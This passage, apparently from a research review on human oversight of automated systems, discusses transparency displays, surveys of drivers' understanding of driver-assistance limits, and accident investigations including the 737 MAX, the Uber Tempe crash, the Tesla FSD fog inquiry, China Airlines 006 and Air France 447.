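A maker that tested only in familiar conditions would report that the system warns operators of 90% of its failures. Over all 10,000 hours, it warns them of about 55%, and nearly nine in ten of the failures without warning happen in the 2% of hours when conditions are unfamiliar. By then, the operator might reasonably have learned to assume that the system is safe when it gives no warning.

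Real monitors can have a similar weakness. For example, the monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues built for a person detector helped much less on images with rain, snow or fog than on ordinary photographs.

An operator therefore needs to know the assumptions behind the estimate. "92%, assuming a dry floor" is more useful than "92%", because an operator who sees a wet floor knows that the assumption is false. Stating assumptions helps only when the designers thought to list the relevant ones and the operator can check them.

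### Transparent displays when the machine is wrong

Experiments seem to disagree about whether transparency helps people catch a machine's errors. Much of the disagreement makes sense if the experiments are sorted by whether the failure also affected the information on the display.

In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues and in the simulated Mars landings, the advice was sometimes wrong, but the accurate information shown with it helped people reject the bad advice. For the pilots who flew in icing conditions, the information itself could be wrong, and when it was, it did more harm than good.

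So a display helps most when it shows something the failure hasn't affected. This doesn't fully explain the results, since Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that transparency made people more likely to accept wrong advice even in a task similar to those where it had helped. Reasons can persuade people as well as inform them, and persuading them helps only if the advice is right. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were twice as likely to comply with a drone's route planner when they could see why it proposed a change, and their compliance no longer depended on how much they trusted it.

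The drone crews' progress with display failures fits the same pattern. When the photographer's screen lost the drone's status, a teammate still had the correct readings and could send them. When the pilot misunderstood a waypoint, nobody else was flying the drone, so the crew had to infer the mistake from what the drone did next. The crews got better at handling display failures and worse at handling the pilot's misunderstandings, though the experiment did not isolate this factor.

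Failures also tend to come when people have the least time to read. Scali and Macredie (2019), in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, argue that transparency breaks down when events move too fast, become too hard to predict or involve too many objects. They propose that the machine then switch to a simpler picture. In their example, a software navigator normally gives a human pilot the exact position of every waypoint. When the waypoints multiply, it shows only the next one and a map of where the rest are concentrated.

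They had not tested the idea, which has its own risks. The operator has to get used to a new kind of display during the busiest part of the job, so Scali and Macredie want people to practise with both versions beforehand. The simpler display also leaves things out, and in unfamiliar conditions the designers can't be sure which details are safe to drop. A car that reduced its display to "road clear" as the fog thickened would be easy to read, but it would hide a fact the driver needs, that the camera can see only 60 metres.

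Kargarnovin and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, conclude from 104 studies that transparency should help people decide when to rely on a machine without adding to their burden. To help during failures, a display also needs information from a source that doesn't fail with the machine. In fog, that could be a roadside visibility sensor, a radar echo that the software is ignoring, or the distance to the farthest lamp post the driver can see.

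## Surveys and long-term studies of what users believe

Surveys suggest that many car owners do not know about limits such as fog impairing the car's cameras, and long-term studies suggest that those who have read about such limits can forget them. A driver can judge how thick fog is from the farthest lamp post in view, but that helps only if the driver knows that fog impairs the cameras.

### How researchers find out what people believe

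Researchers infer a mental model from what people say, draw, sort or predict. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven ways to do this, each with its own limitations.

Large surveys of drivers rely on questionnaires, which are cheap and easy to score. A typical item might be "The system works normally in thick fog: true or false?" Guessing inflates the scores. If 70% of owners answer correctly, and those who don't know guess at random, only 40% knew the answer. The question can also prompt the right answer, since someone who would never think about the cameras while driving in fog may work it out when asked about fog. And a questionnaire can reveal only the mistakes its designers thought to ask about.

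Drawing gives people more freedom. A driver might sketch the camera, the software and the brakes, with arrows showing how the driver thinks the parts are connected. But the sketch may not show how far the camera can see. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which the quality of people's diagrams did not match how well they predicted what the system would do.

In a "teach-back", users explain the system in their own words, and researchers compare the account with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues break down an expert's explanation of ordinary cruise control into six statements, such as "the control unit calculates the car's speed". A user who mentioned three of them would score 50% for completeness, but might have known the other three and thought them too obvious to mention. Explaining something also improves people's understanding of it, so drivers interviewed every month may learn from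 the interviews.

In similarity-rating studies, people judge how alike concepts are or sort concept cards into groups. A driver who puts "fog" with "dirty lens" probably thinks both block a camera, while one who puts it with "night" and "rain" may think of it as a condition the car can handle. A researcher can learn little about processes from these groups, and so would still not know whether the first driver expects the car to slow down.

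In prediction tasks, researchers show people a scene and ask what the system will do. Of the methods for studying users' beliefs, this is the closest to a supervisor's job. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking people how confident they are and why they made the prediction, since a false belief can lead to a correct prediction.

They advise using more than one method, because people can do well on one test and badly on another. In an experiment by Berry and Broadbent, for example, people could control a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that results from different methods are hard to compare, because each method is based on different assumptions about what a mental model is. Systems that change are also harder to study, because researchers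 need a correct answer to score people against, and an update can make that answer wrong.

### What owners know about their cars

*Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (McDonald, Carney and McGehee, 2018) reports a survey of owners for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity linked to motoring clubs. The researchers wrote to 10,000 owners of recent models and received 1,380 responses, of which 1,212 were eligible and complete. About 500 people answered detailed questions on each technology.

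Two trade-press reports, Shop Owner's *AAA Researches Vehicle Owners’ Experiences, Understanding Of ADAS* and PropertyCasualty360's *Drivers rely too heavily on new vehicle safety tech, AAA research finds* (2018), give some of the error rates. The table lists them alongside earlier surveys that McDonald and colleagues review.

| Survey | Owners | What they did not know | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
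| Jenness and colleagues, 2007 | More than 1,500 with a radar-based reversing aid | That the aid had any limits | 81% |
| Jenness and colleagues, 2008 | 370 with adaptive cruise control | Some of its important limits | 72% |
| Larsson, 2012 | 130 with adaptive cruise control in a Volvo | That it had any limits | Nearly 30% |
| McDonald and colleagues, 2018 | About 500 with blind-spot monitoring | Its limits, or they had false beliefs about it | Nearly 80% |
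| McDonald and colleagues, 2018 | About 500 with automatic emergency braking | That dirt, ice or snow could block its cameras or sensors | 33% |

These percentages depend heavily on the question asked. An owner who knew of one limit and not another could count as ignorant in the 2008 cruise-control survey and informed in the 2012 one, which may help explain the gap between their results. The result on blocked sensors is the most relevant to fog. It suggests that about two-thirds of owners knew that something could block the sensors, but an owner who knows that snow can cover a lens may not know how far a clean camera can see in fog.

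Some owners don't know which driver-assistance systems their cars have. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 Americans whose cars came with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard, according to an equipment guide. About 17% wrongly said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29% wrongly said it had no lane-keeping assistance. Some of those who were wrong were confident in their answers. Because every car in the sample had both systems, the survey could not detect the more dangerous mistake of believing a car has a system that it lacks.

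Far fewer drivers appear confused when a survey asks them whether they are unsure. In *I don’t know if I use it*, Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) reanalysed a survey of 838 drivers in which about 6% gave the title's answer for adaptive cruise control and 4% for lane-keeping assistance. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between their results is only suggestive. But Mohammad and colleagues acknowledge that drivers who are wrong without realising it can't report being unsure.

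Self-ratings can also misrepresent what users understand. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 3,466 drivers through an online crowdsourcing platform. Drivers who had bought their car new rated their understanding of adaptive cruise control higher than those who had bought a used car, but the two groups did equally well on a test, and both had an incomplete understanding. Owning the system may not teach people much about it. Mason and colleagues cite a study by DeGuzman and Donmez in which owners of adaptive cruise control scored 52% on a test of how it works and non-owners scored 47%, and both groups knew similarly little about its limits.

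The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US group funded by insurers, has surveyed regular users of systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a sample of about 600 users, split equally among three systems. According to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

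These alarming figures measure drivers' comfort rather than their knowledge. A driver may know that the car needs supervision and still feel comfortable not supervising it. Convenience could also affect whether drivers intervene. For a later IIHS survey, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, researchers asked 1,260 owners what they would do in unnerving situations. Drivers whose systems stayed on when they steered were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people may hesitate to intervene if they have to switch the system back on each time. Owners chose their cars, though, so the difference could also come from differences between the people who buy each make.

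The surveys by McDonald and colleagues, Mason and colleagues, and Mohammad and colleagues did not focus mainly on software updates. Comparisons with factory equipment lists would also miss any changes made by later updates. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026), a project that runs until mid-2027, could lead to a regular survey. Repeated surveys might show whether owners' beliefs keep up with updates, if researchers record each car's software version.

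### Three descriptions of the same system

Surveys show what people believe at one moment, but not how they came to believe it. Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems of Chemnitz University of Technology tracked beliefs over time in an experiment published in 2013. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes this experiment and a later one on real roads.

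In one study, 51 people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using identical adaptive cruise control. They were in three matched groups of 17, which differed only in the description of the system they received beforehand. The first group's description was correct, the second's was idealised and left out the system's problems, and the third's added problems that never occurred.

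The researchers used questionnaires to track beliefs, trust and acceptance. They measured situation awareness by giving the drivers a continuous visual task to do while driving. They reasoned that a driver who expects trouble will do less of the task and watch the road instead.

| Description | What happened to beliefs | Trust and acceptance | Attention when the system might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
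| Correct | Became the pattern the other groups moved towards | Rose steadily | Drivers cut back on the other task in advance |
| Problems left out | Moved towards the correct group's as drivers met the problems | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers cut back only after first meeting a problem |
| False problems added | Moved towards the correct group's as the false problems faded | Started lower, then rose steadily | Drivers were already less wary by the second drive |

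With experience, drivers who had expected no problems therefore learned about the ones they met, and those who had expected too many stopped believing in the ones that never occurred. Learning about a failure by encountering it is risky outside a simulator, because the driver is unprepared for it.

The correct and idealised groups drove with the same flawed system, but trust rose in the drivers who had expected its problems and fell in those who had not. A manufacturer that hides a limit to protect its customers' confidence may therefore gain that confidence only briefly. The experiment does not show which group's trust was better calibrated. Trust that rises with every drive could eventually become too high, even if it began with an accurate description.

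### Limits that drivers never meet

Forgetting problems that never occurred was useful to drivers in the simulator, because the system did not have those problems. On a real road, a driver can't tell whether the system is free of a problem or the problem just hasn't occurred yet.

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, studied this with 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. The drivers began by reading the owner's manual, so they knew about the system's real limits. They then drove a test car along the same route ten times in two months. Learning, trust and acceptance followed the "power law of learning", in which gains are large at first and then shrink. For a task that people get faster at, the law is:

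Time in session N = time in session 1 × N^(−b)

If b is 0.3, a value invented for illustration, a task that takes 10 seconds in the first session takes 6.2 seconds in the fifth and 5.0 in the tenth. About three-quarters of the improvement over ten sessions therefore comes in the first five. In the road study, all the measures levelled off after the fifth session, or about 185 km and three and a half hours of driving.

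However, limits that the drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models, while their trust settled at a high level. This combination is worrying for the driver in the fog. If fog thick enough to blind the cameras occurs at random on one trip in 500, a driver who makes 500 trips a year has a 37% chance of not encountering it that year, and may by then have forgotten the warning in the manual.

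The study had only 15 drivers, and repeating one route probably made their learning level off sooner, because they soon stopped seeing new situations. But the simulator study found similar fading. Based on both studies, Beggiato sensibly recommends that cars periodically remind drivers of the system's limits, for example on the dashboard screen.

Longer experience seems to help only partly. The AAA Foundation followed 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Its *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) reports that their knowledge of the system improved somewhat after six months. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, another account of the study, reports that knowledge of the system's limits is often the weaker part of drivers' mental models, though it matters more in unusual situations.

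Some limits are hard to discover even when drivers encounter them. McDonald and colleagues cite an experiment in which 24 people drove a simulator at various speeds with a lane-departure warning that worked only above a minimum speed. After five trials, 20 still believed it worked at any speed. Drivers can't tell from silence alone whether such a warning is off or has detected no lane departure.

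Experience with a system does not reliably protect people when it reaches a limit. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) describes a simulator study in which 26 people, some of them regular users of the system, came upon a stopped vehicle. Both users and non-users were at greater risk of a collision with adaptive cruise control than when they drove manually. Among users, beliefs about how the system would behave in this situation correlated strongly with the safety margins they kept.

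### What briefing and practice can do

*The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, reports an experiment with 78 drivers. A modest amount of information about what adaptive cruise control does and where it fails produced large differences, at least at first, in how well drivers understood the system and then in how they drove. Drivers with weak mental models responded later and got closer to the hazard.

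This seems to conflict with the drone experiment described earlier, in which training on the autonomous pilot's shortcomings steadied trust but did not improve performance. The results may differ because a driver who knows that the system won't respond to a hazard also knows to brake, while a drone crew that knew its pilot was unreliable still had to work out what had gone wrong and who needed which message.

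Practice with failures may help people remember them. In another experiment, drivers who encountered rare cruise-control failures as well as routine traffic understood the system better throughout four sessions than drivers who encountered only routine traffic. This fits Beggiato's finding that experience keeps knowledge active. It also suggests that a simulator could let drivers practice in conditions, such as fog, that they may not encounter in a year on the road.

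These results support Christopher Miller's proposal to give users some information before or after they use the automation, rather than during use, but one briefing is not enough because its effect fades.

Car sellers often don't give buyers this briefing. In a survey by Mason and colleagues, fewer than one in six buyers said the seller had told them what conditions the systems needed or when they might not work. In a study cited by McDonald and colleagues, researchers posed as customers at 18 US dealerships. Only six salespeople explained the safety technology thoroughly, and two gave wrong information that mattered for safety. People who borrow or rent cars are even harder to reach. In Mason's survey, 92% of respondents wanted to learn about these systems when buying a new car and 73% when buying a used one, but fewer did when borrowing or renting.

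After-action review, in which people go over what happened once the work is finished, could fill some of the gaps. Miller cites evidence for debriefing, but it comes from human teams. Lindley and colleagues list review after the event as one of four forms of oversight for AI agents that write software, but they did not design their case studies to test whether it improves people's understanding.

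Such a review would suit the fog problem because it could supply the feedback that a safe drive in fog does not. A car could report that evening, "For four minutes today the cameras could see only 60 metres, and the car did not slow down." If the car had not detected the fog, its maker could look for it afterwards in weather records, which don't depend on the cameras. The car could also ask the driver to say what the car would have done about a stopped lorry, then show the answer. Hoffman and colleagues' evidence that people learn by explaining gives some reason to think this would work better than the report alone.

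### From car owners to trained operators

Most of this evidence comes from private motorists, who are a poor match for military pilots or control-room staff. Motorists choose whether to read the manual and aren't tested on it, whereas employers can require training, repeat it every year and hold debriefings. Trained operators therefore probably hold fewer mistaken beliefs about their equipment than the car owners surveyed.

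The finding that unused knowledge fades is more likely to apply to professionals, since the fading seems to depend on how rarely people encounter the automation's limits, and professionals may work for years without seeing a particular failure. Regular training on rare failures is a direct remedy, but only for failures the instructors know about.

Research on adaptive automation has a bigger gap. Beggiato and Krems's experiment used the same cruise control on every drive, so it shows how people learn a fixed system. Researchers could repeat it with trained operators, change the system before the third drive, and tell only half of the operators about the change. This could show how long the old beliefs last and whether a briefing is enough to replace them.

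## Accident and defect investigations

Aircraft and test cars record much of their sensor data and actions, so investigators can often reconstruct an accident to a fraction of a second. They can work out what the sensors registered, what the software inferred, what the operator could see and hear, and what the operator could have known. Unlike researchers using a simulator, they can't choose which failures to study or run the same failure again with a better display.

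### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, which had a new function called MCAS. If the wings met the air at too steep an angle, which can cause a stall, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft measured this angle, the *angle of attack*, with a vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

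Indonesia's accident investigation committee, the KNKT, published its final report on the Lion Air crash in 2019. Mechanics had just fitted a left angle-of-attack vane that a repair shop had miscalibrated, so it read about 21 degrees too high. The right vane worked normally, but MCAS was using only the left one and did not compare the two. The software therefore calculated that the nose was dangerously high while the aircraft was climbing normally.

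MCAS could push the nose down for up to about ten seconds at a time. The pilots could stop it with a switch on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds after they released the switch. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft then dived into the sea.

The pilots had many warnings, but none identified the cause. The captain's control column shook to signal a stall that wasn't happening. Alerts showed disagreements between the left and right airspeed readings and between the left and right altitude readings, because the computers use the angle of attack to correct both. The wheels beside the pilots' knees turned whenever the tail moved, but they also turn in normal flight.

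Boeing had meant every MAX to display an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the two vanes gave different readings. By mistake, the software showed it only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The US House transportation committee found in 2020 that more than 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert. Boeing had discovered the mistake in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020.

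A working alert would have pointed to the vanes, but not to MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual and training. The crew would still have had to work out why a faulty vane was moving the tail. The alert might have been more useful to mechanics. The KNKT notes that the crew of the previous flight never saw the message and so couldn't report it, which made the faulty vane harder to find.

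That previous flight, the evening before in the same aircraft with the same faulty vane, ended safely. Its crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, as an existing checklist for a runaway tail recommends. This let them deal with the fault without knowing that MCAS existed. Their written report mentioned the airspeed and altitude problems but left out the shaking column and the switches they had used, so the next crew took off without knowing that switching off the motor had worked.

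Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in a 2019 safety recommendation report that Boeing's simulator tests had simulated the tail's movement but not the faulty vane or the alarms it set off. The test pilots therefore faced a much easier diagnosis than the Lion Air crew.

The Ethiopian pilots should have been better informed than the crew in the first crash, because Boeing and the US aviation regulator had since directed airlines to the checklist. Soon after take-off, their left vane read 74.5 degrees and the right one 15.3. The crew knew which checklist applied and switched off the electric motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand, as the checklist required. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

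### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with one safety operator on board. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its lidar soon afterwards. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

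| Seconds before impact | What the software classed her as | What it expected her to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Stay out of the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Travel along the next lane, or stay still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's lane |
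| 1.2 | Bicycle | Move into the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept losing the clearest sign of danger, her steady movement towards the car's lane. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency manoeuvre, to prevent false alarms from causing unnecessary hard braking. The operator heard an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. Until then, nothing had alerted her to the object ahead or to the software's difficulty classifying it.

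The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. She could have seen Herzberg by watching the road, but she had no way of knowing that the car had been failing to identify Herzberg for several seconds.

An earlier alarm might have worked even for a distracted operator. A car travelling at 44 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the operator would have needed 57 metres, or 2.9 seconds' warning. The car had detected an object almost three seconds before the alarm would have had to sound. But if it had sounded an alarm for every object it had difficulty classifying, the operator might have heard alarms constantly and learned to ignore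 them.

Uber had removed two other safeguards. It had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the previous autumn, and it disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in fog, glare and dust

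NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024, covering four crashes and about 2.4 million cars. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. By then it had linked the alleged defect to nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and was examining six more incidents. The agency must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026).

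The published summaries contain much less detail about each crash than the aviation reports. They list glare and airborne obscurants such as fog and dust as the causes of the cameras' impairment, but do not include the images. NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's answers, and in each of them the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The drivers received either no alert or one that came too late. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the cars' videos and for reconstructions of the dashboard display just before each crash to find out what else the drivers could see.

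In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA defines the problem as conditions the car "cannot clear", and notes that wipers can deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness. An owner who, like the driver in the earlier example, believes the car copes with bad weather could easily miss that distinction.

Tesla's public statements may have encouraged that belief. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 examples and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who had posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. By contrast, Tesla states in a footnote on its website that drivers must actively supervise the system. NHTSA also asks Tesla to assess how well customers' expectations match what the system can do in poor visibility.

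#### The revised warning system

Tesla began revising its system for detecting degraded cameras on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry almost 21 months later, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Many owners probably didn't know either, though how they should interpret seeing no warning on the dashboard depends on which version they have.

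According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. That could mean an earlier warning rather than a prevented crash. The summaries do not explain why the update would not have affected the other six. It might not have detected the conditions, or might have detected them too late for the driver to respond.

An update in 2024 turned Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In its July letter, NHTSA asked why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. A driver looking at the road or a phone can easily miss a silent message on the screen. Owners who had learned to listen for the chime might also take its absence as a sign that the cameras were working. The change can't explain the fatal crash of November 2023, which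 happened before it, and the published documents do not link it to any of the other crashes.

Tesla may have had a reasonable motive, since frequent alarms annoy people and can lead them to ignore important ones. The letter also includes questions about how Tesla has reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility since April 2023, and whether this made the system miss more real problems. Uber faced a similar trade-off when it added its one-second delay.

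NHTSA has asked for each of the intervals that use up a driver's time: from when an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition until the alert, and from the alert until the system disengages.

Suppose a car is doing 70 mph when fog starts to impair its cameras, ten seconds before it would reach a stopped lorry. If the system takes four seconds to recognise the fog and three more to sound an alert, the driver has three seconds left. In the heartbeat experiment, the better-informed drivers took 2.1 seconds to react. The Highway Code's braking distance at 70 mph is 75 metres, so a driver who reacted that quickly would need about 141 metres to stop. At 70 mph, the car would cover that distance in 4.5 seconds, so the system would have to recognise the fog and sound the alert within 5.5 seconds instead of seven.

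#### The position in December 2026

Tesla was due to answer the letter by 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Those eight include the requests for crash records, the history of updates and the full list of driver alerts. The answer about the alert's colour and chime was still due in August.

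The public may never see the answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla sought confidential treatment for all of one earlier response, so the agency could not publish any version of it.

*Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, October 2026) described the investigation as still under way. As far as public reports show, it was still under way in December, and the alleged defect had not been established.

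Meanwhile, Tesla began sending version 15 of the system to early-access users in November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The update adds a live view of the car's planned actions. This could help drivers anticipate those actions, but it would not reveal a vehicle the cameras had missed.

The release notes for version 15 also list "improved speed handling" in bad weather, but do not specify whether the car will now slow down sooner in fog. They list less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster driving profiles, so drivers who use those profiles may get fewer reminders to watch the road. These reminders matter most when the cameras fail without warning.

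### Two airliners at cruising height

China Airlines Flight 006, the Boeing 747 in Donald Norman's example of poor feedback, was at 41,000 feet over the Pacific on 19 February 1985 when its outer right engine lost power. The autopilot couldn't use the rudder to counter the pull to the right, so it kept turning the control wheel left, up to the autopilot's limit of about 23 degrees.

The instruments showed the failing engine and the falling airspeed, and the pilots could see the control wheel turning. No alarm warned them that the autopilot was nearing the limit of its control authority, and the captain was concentrating on the engine and airspeed. When he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and dived into cloud. The pilots then saw such extreme angles on their attitude indicators that they thought the instruments had failed. They regained control at about 9,500 feet, and all 274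 people on board survived.

In its 1986 report, the NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. These findings are compatible with Norman's explanation, since the captain could have checked the wheel, and a message such as "autopilot near its limit" would have given him a reason to.

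On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The computers detected inconsistent airspeeds and immediately disconnected the autopilot. They also switched the flight controls to a mode that no longer prevented a stall.

The crew learned at once that they had to fly the aircraft themselves, but they saw no message that the airspeeds disagreed. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, identified the lack of a message as one possible reason the pilots did not understand the problem. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The probes cleared within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

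On Air France Flight 447, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. According to the BEA's 2012 report, this may have confused the crew. A pilot could reasonably have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

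### Failures to notice, to tell and to tell in time

In some of the five cases, the software never detected a problem. In others, it had useful information that reached the operator too late or not at all.

| Case | What the system noticed | What it told the operator | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | MCAS did not check its vane against the other one | False stall warnings, and that speeds and altitudes disagreed | From take-off |
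| Uber, Tempe | An object ahead, but not that it was a pedestrian | Nothing, then an alarm | 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Tesla | In some crashes, apparently nothing | Nothing, or an alert | Just before the crash, if at all |
| China Airlines 006 | A growing need to steer left | Nothing directly, though the wheel moved | As it happened |
| Air France 447 | Inconsistent airspeeds | That the autopilot was off, but not why | At once |

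A clearer display could most easily have helped the crew of Air France 447, because the computers had already detected that the airspeeds disagreed. The 737 MAX also had the necessary information on board, since comparing the readings from its two vanes would have revealed a fault. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to use both vanes and to stay off if their readings differ by more than a set amount.

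Adding a message about degraded cameras would not help if a Tesla's software treated the air as clear when it was not, as in the earlier fog calculation. The car would first need a better way to detect poor visibility, or another source of information, such as radar. In a letter, NHTSA has asked for material on an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone, but the letter does not describe the document's contents.

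In the Tempe crash, a screen showing the system's changing labels for the pedestrian would not have helped the operator, who was looking at her phone. An earlier audible alarm might have worked, if the designers could have made it rare enough for her to take seriously.

Air France 447 and the 737 MAX also don't fit neatly into the three types of failure. The Air France and Lion Air crews received timely warnings, but these did not identify the cause, and the Lion Air crew's stall warning was false. More alarms would probably have made diagnosis harder. Both crews needed one reliable statement of the cause, such as "airspeeds unreliable" or "left vane faulty", and the Lion Air crew also needed to know that a vane fault could move the tail.

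### Limits of the evidence

Investigators study failures, so their reports provide little evidence of how often the same conditions end safely. The BEA examined 13 other cases in which similar aircraft had lost reliable airspeed readings, and the crews kept control in all of them. The missing message therefore did not make a crash inevitable, but it may still have mattered, since some of those crews may have had an easier situation or more time to work it out.

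The Tesla inquiry has the same difficulty. Suppose drivers got a late warning or none in all nine crashes. That would barely distinguish the crashes from safe drives if it also happened on 95% of foggy drives that ended safely, but it would be much stronger evidence if it happened on only 10% of them. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let it calculate crashes per mile. The agency would still need to know how many of those miles were in fog, glare or dust.

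There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. The estimate that the update may have affected three of the nine also comes from Tesla, which has an interest in the result.

Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. A reader who knows about MCAS can pick out the moving tail as the decisive clue, but the Lion Air crew had to find it while dealing with a shaking control column, conflicting instruments and a checklist for a different problem. Investigators can reduce this bias by asking what a crew could have concluded from the information available at each moment. The crew of the previous flight are a useful comparison because they faced the same fault without knowing its cause, but one crew's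 success doesn't show how most pilots would have responded.

Each accident also had several causes, so nobody can say how much a better display would have changed the outcome. The KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the design of MCAS, the badly calibrated vane and the missing alert. In Tempe, the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors. Another investigator could reasonably reverse that order, because Uber chose to rely on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

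Expert investigators sometimes disagree even when they have the same recordings. Ethiopian investigators attributed the vane failure on Flight 302 to an electrical fault that began in manufacturing. The NTSB thought something, most likely a bird, had hit the vane, and criticised the Ethiopian report for paying too little attention to the crew's performance.

Investigators have the most difficulty establishing what operators believed. Cockpit recordings provide some evidence, but in car crashes the only evidence is usually the driver's own account, which may be mistaken or self-serving. After a Tesla struck a parked police car in California in October 2026, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was on. The car's logs could confirm whether it was,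 but they would not show what the driver thought the system could do.
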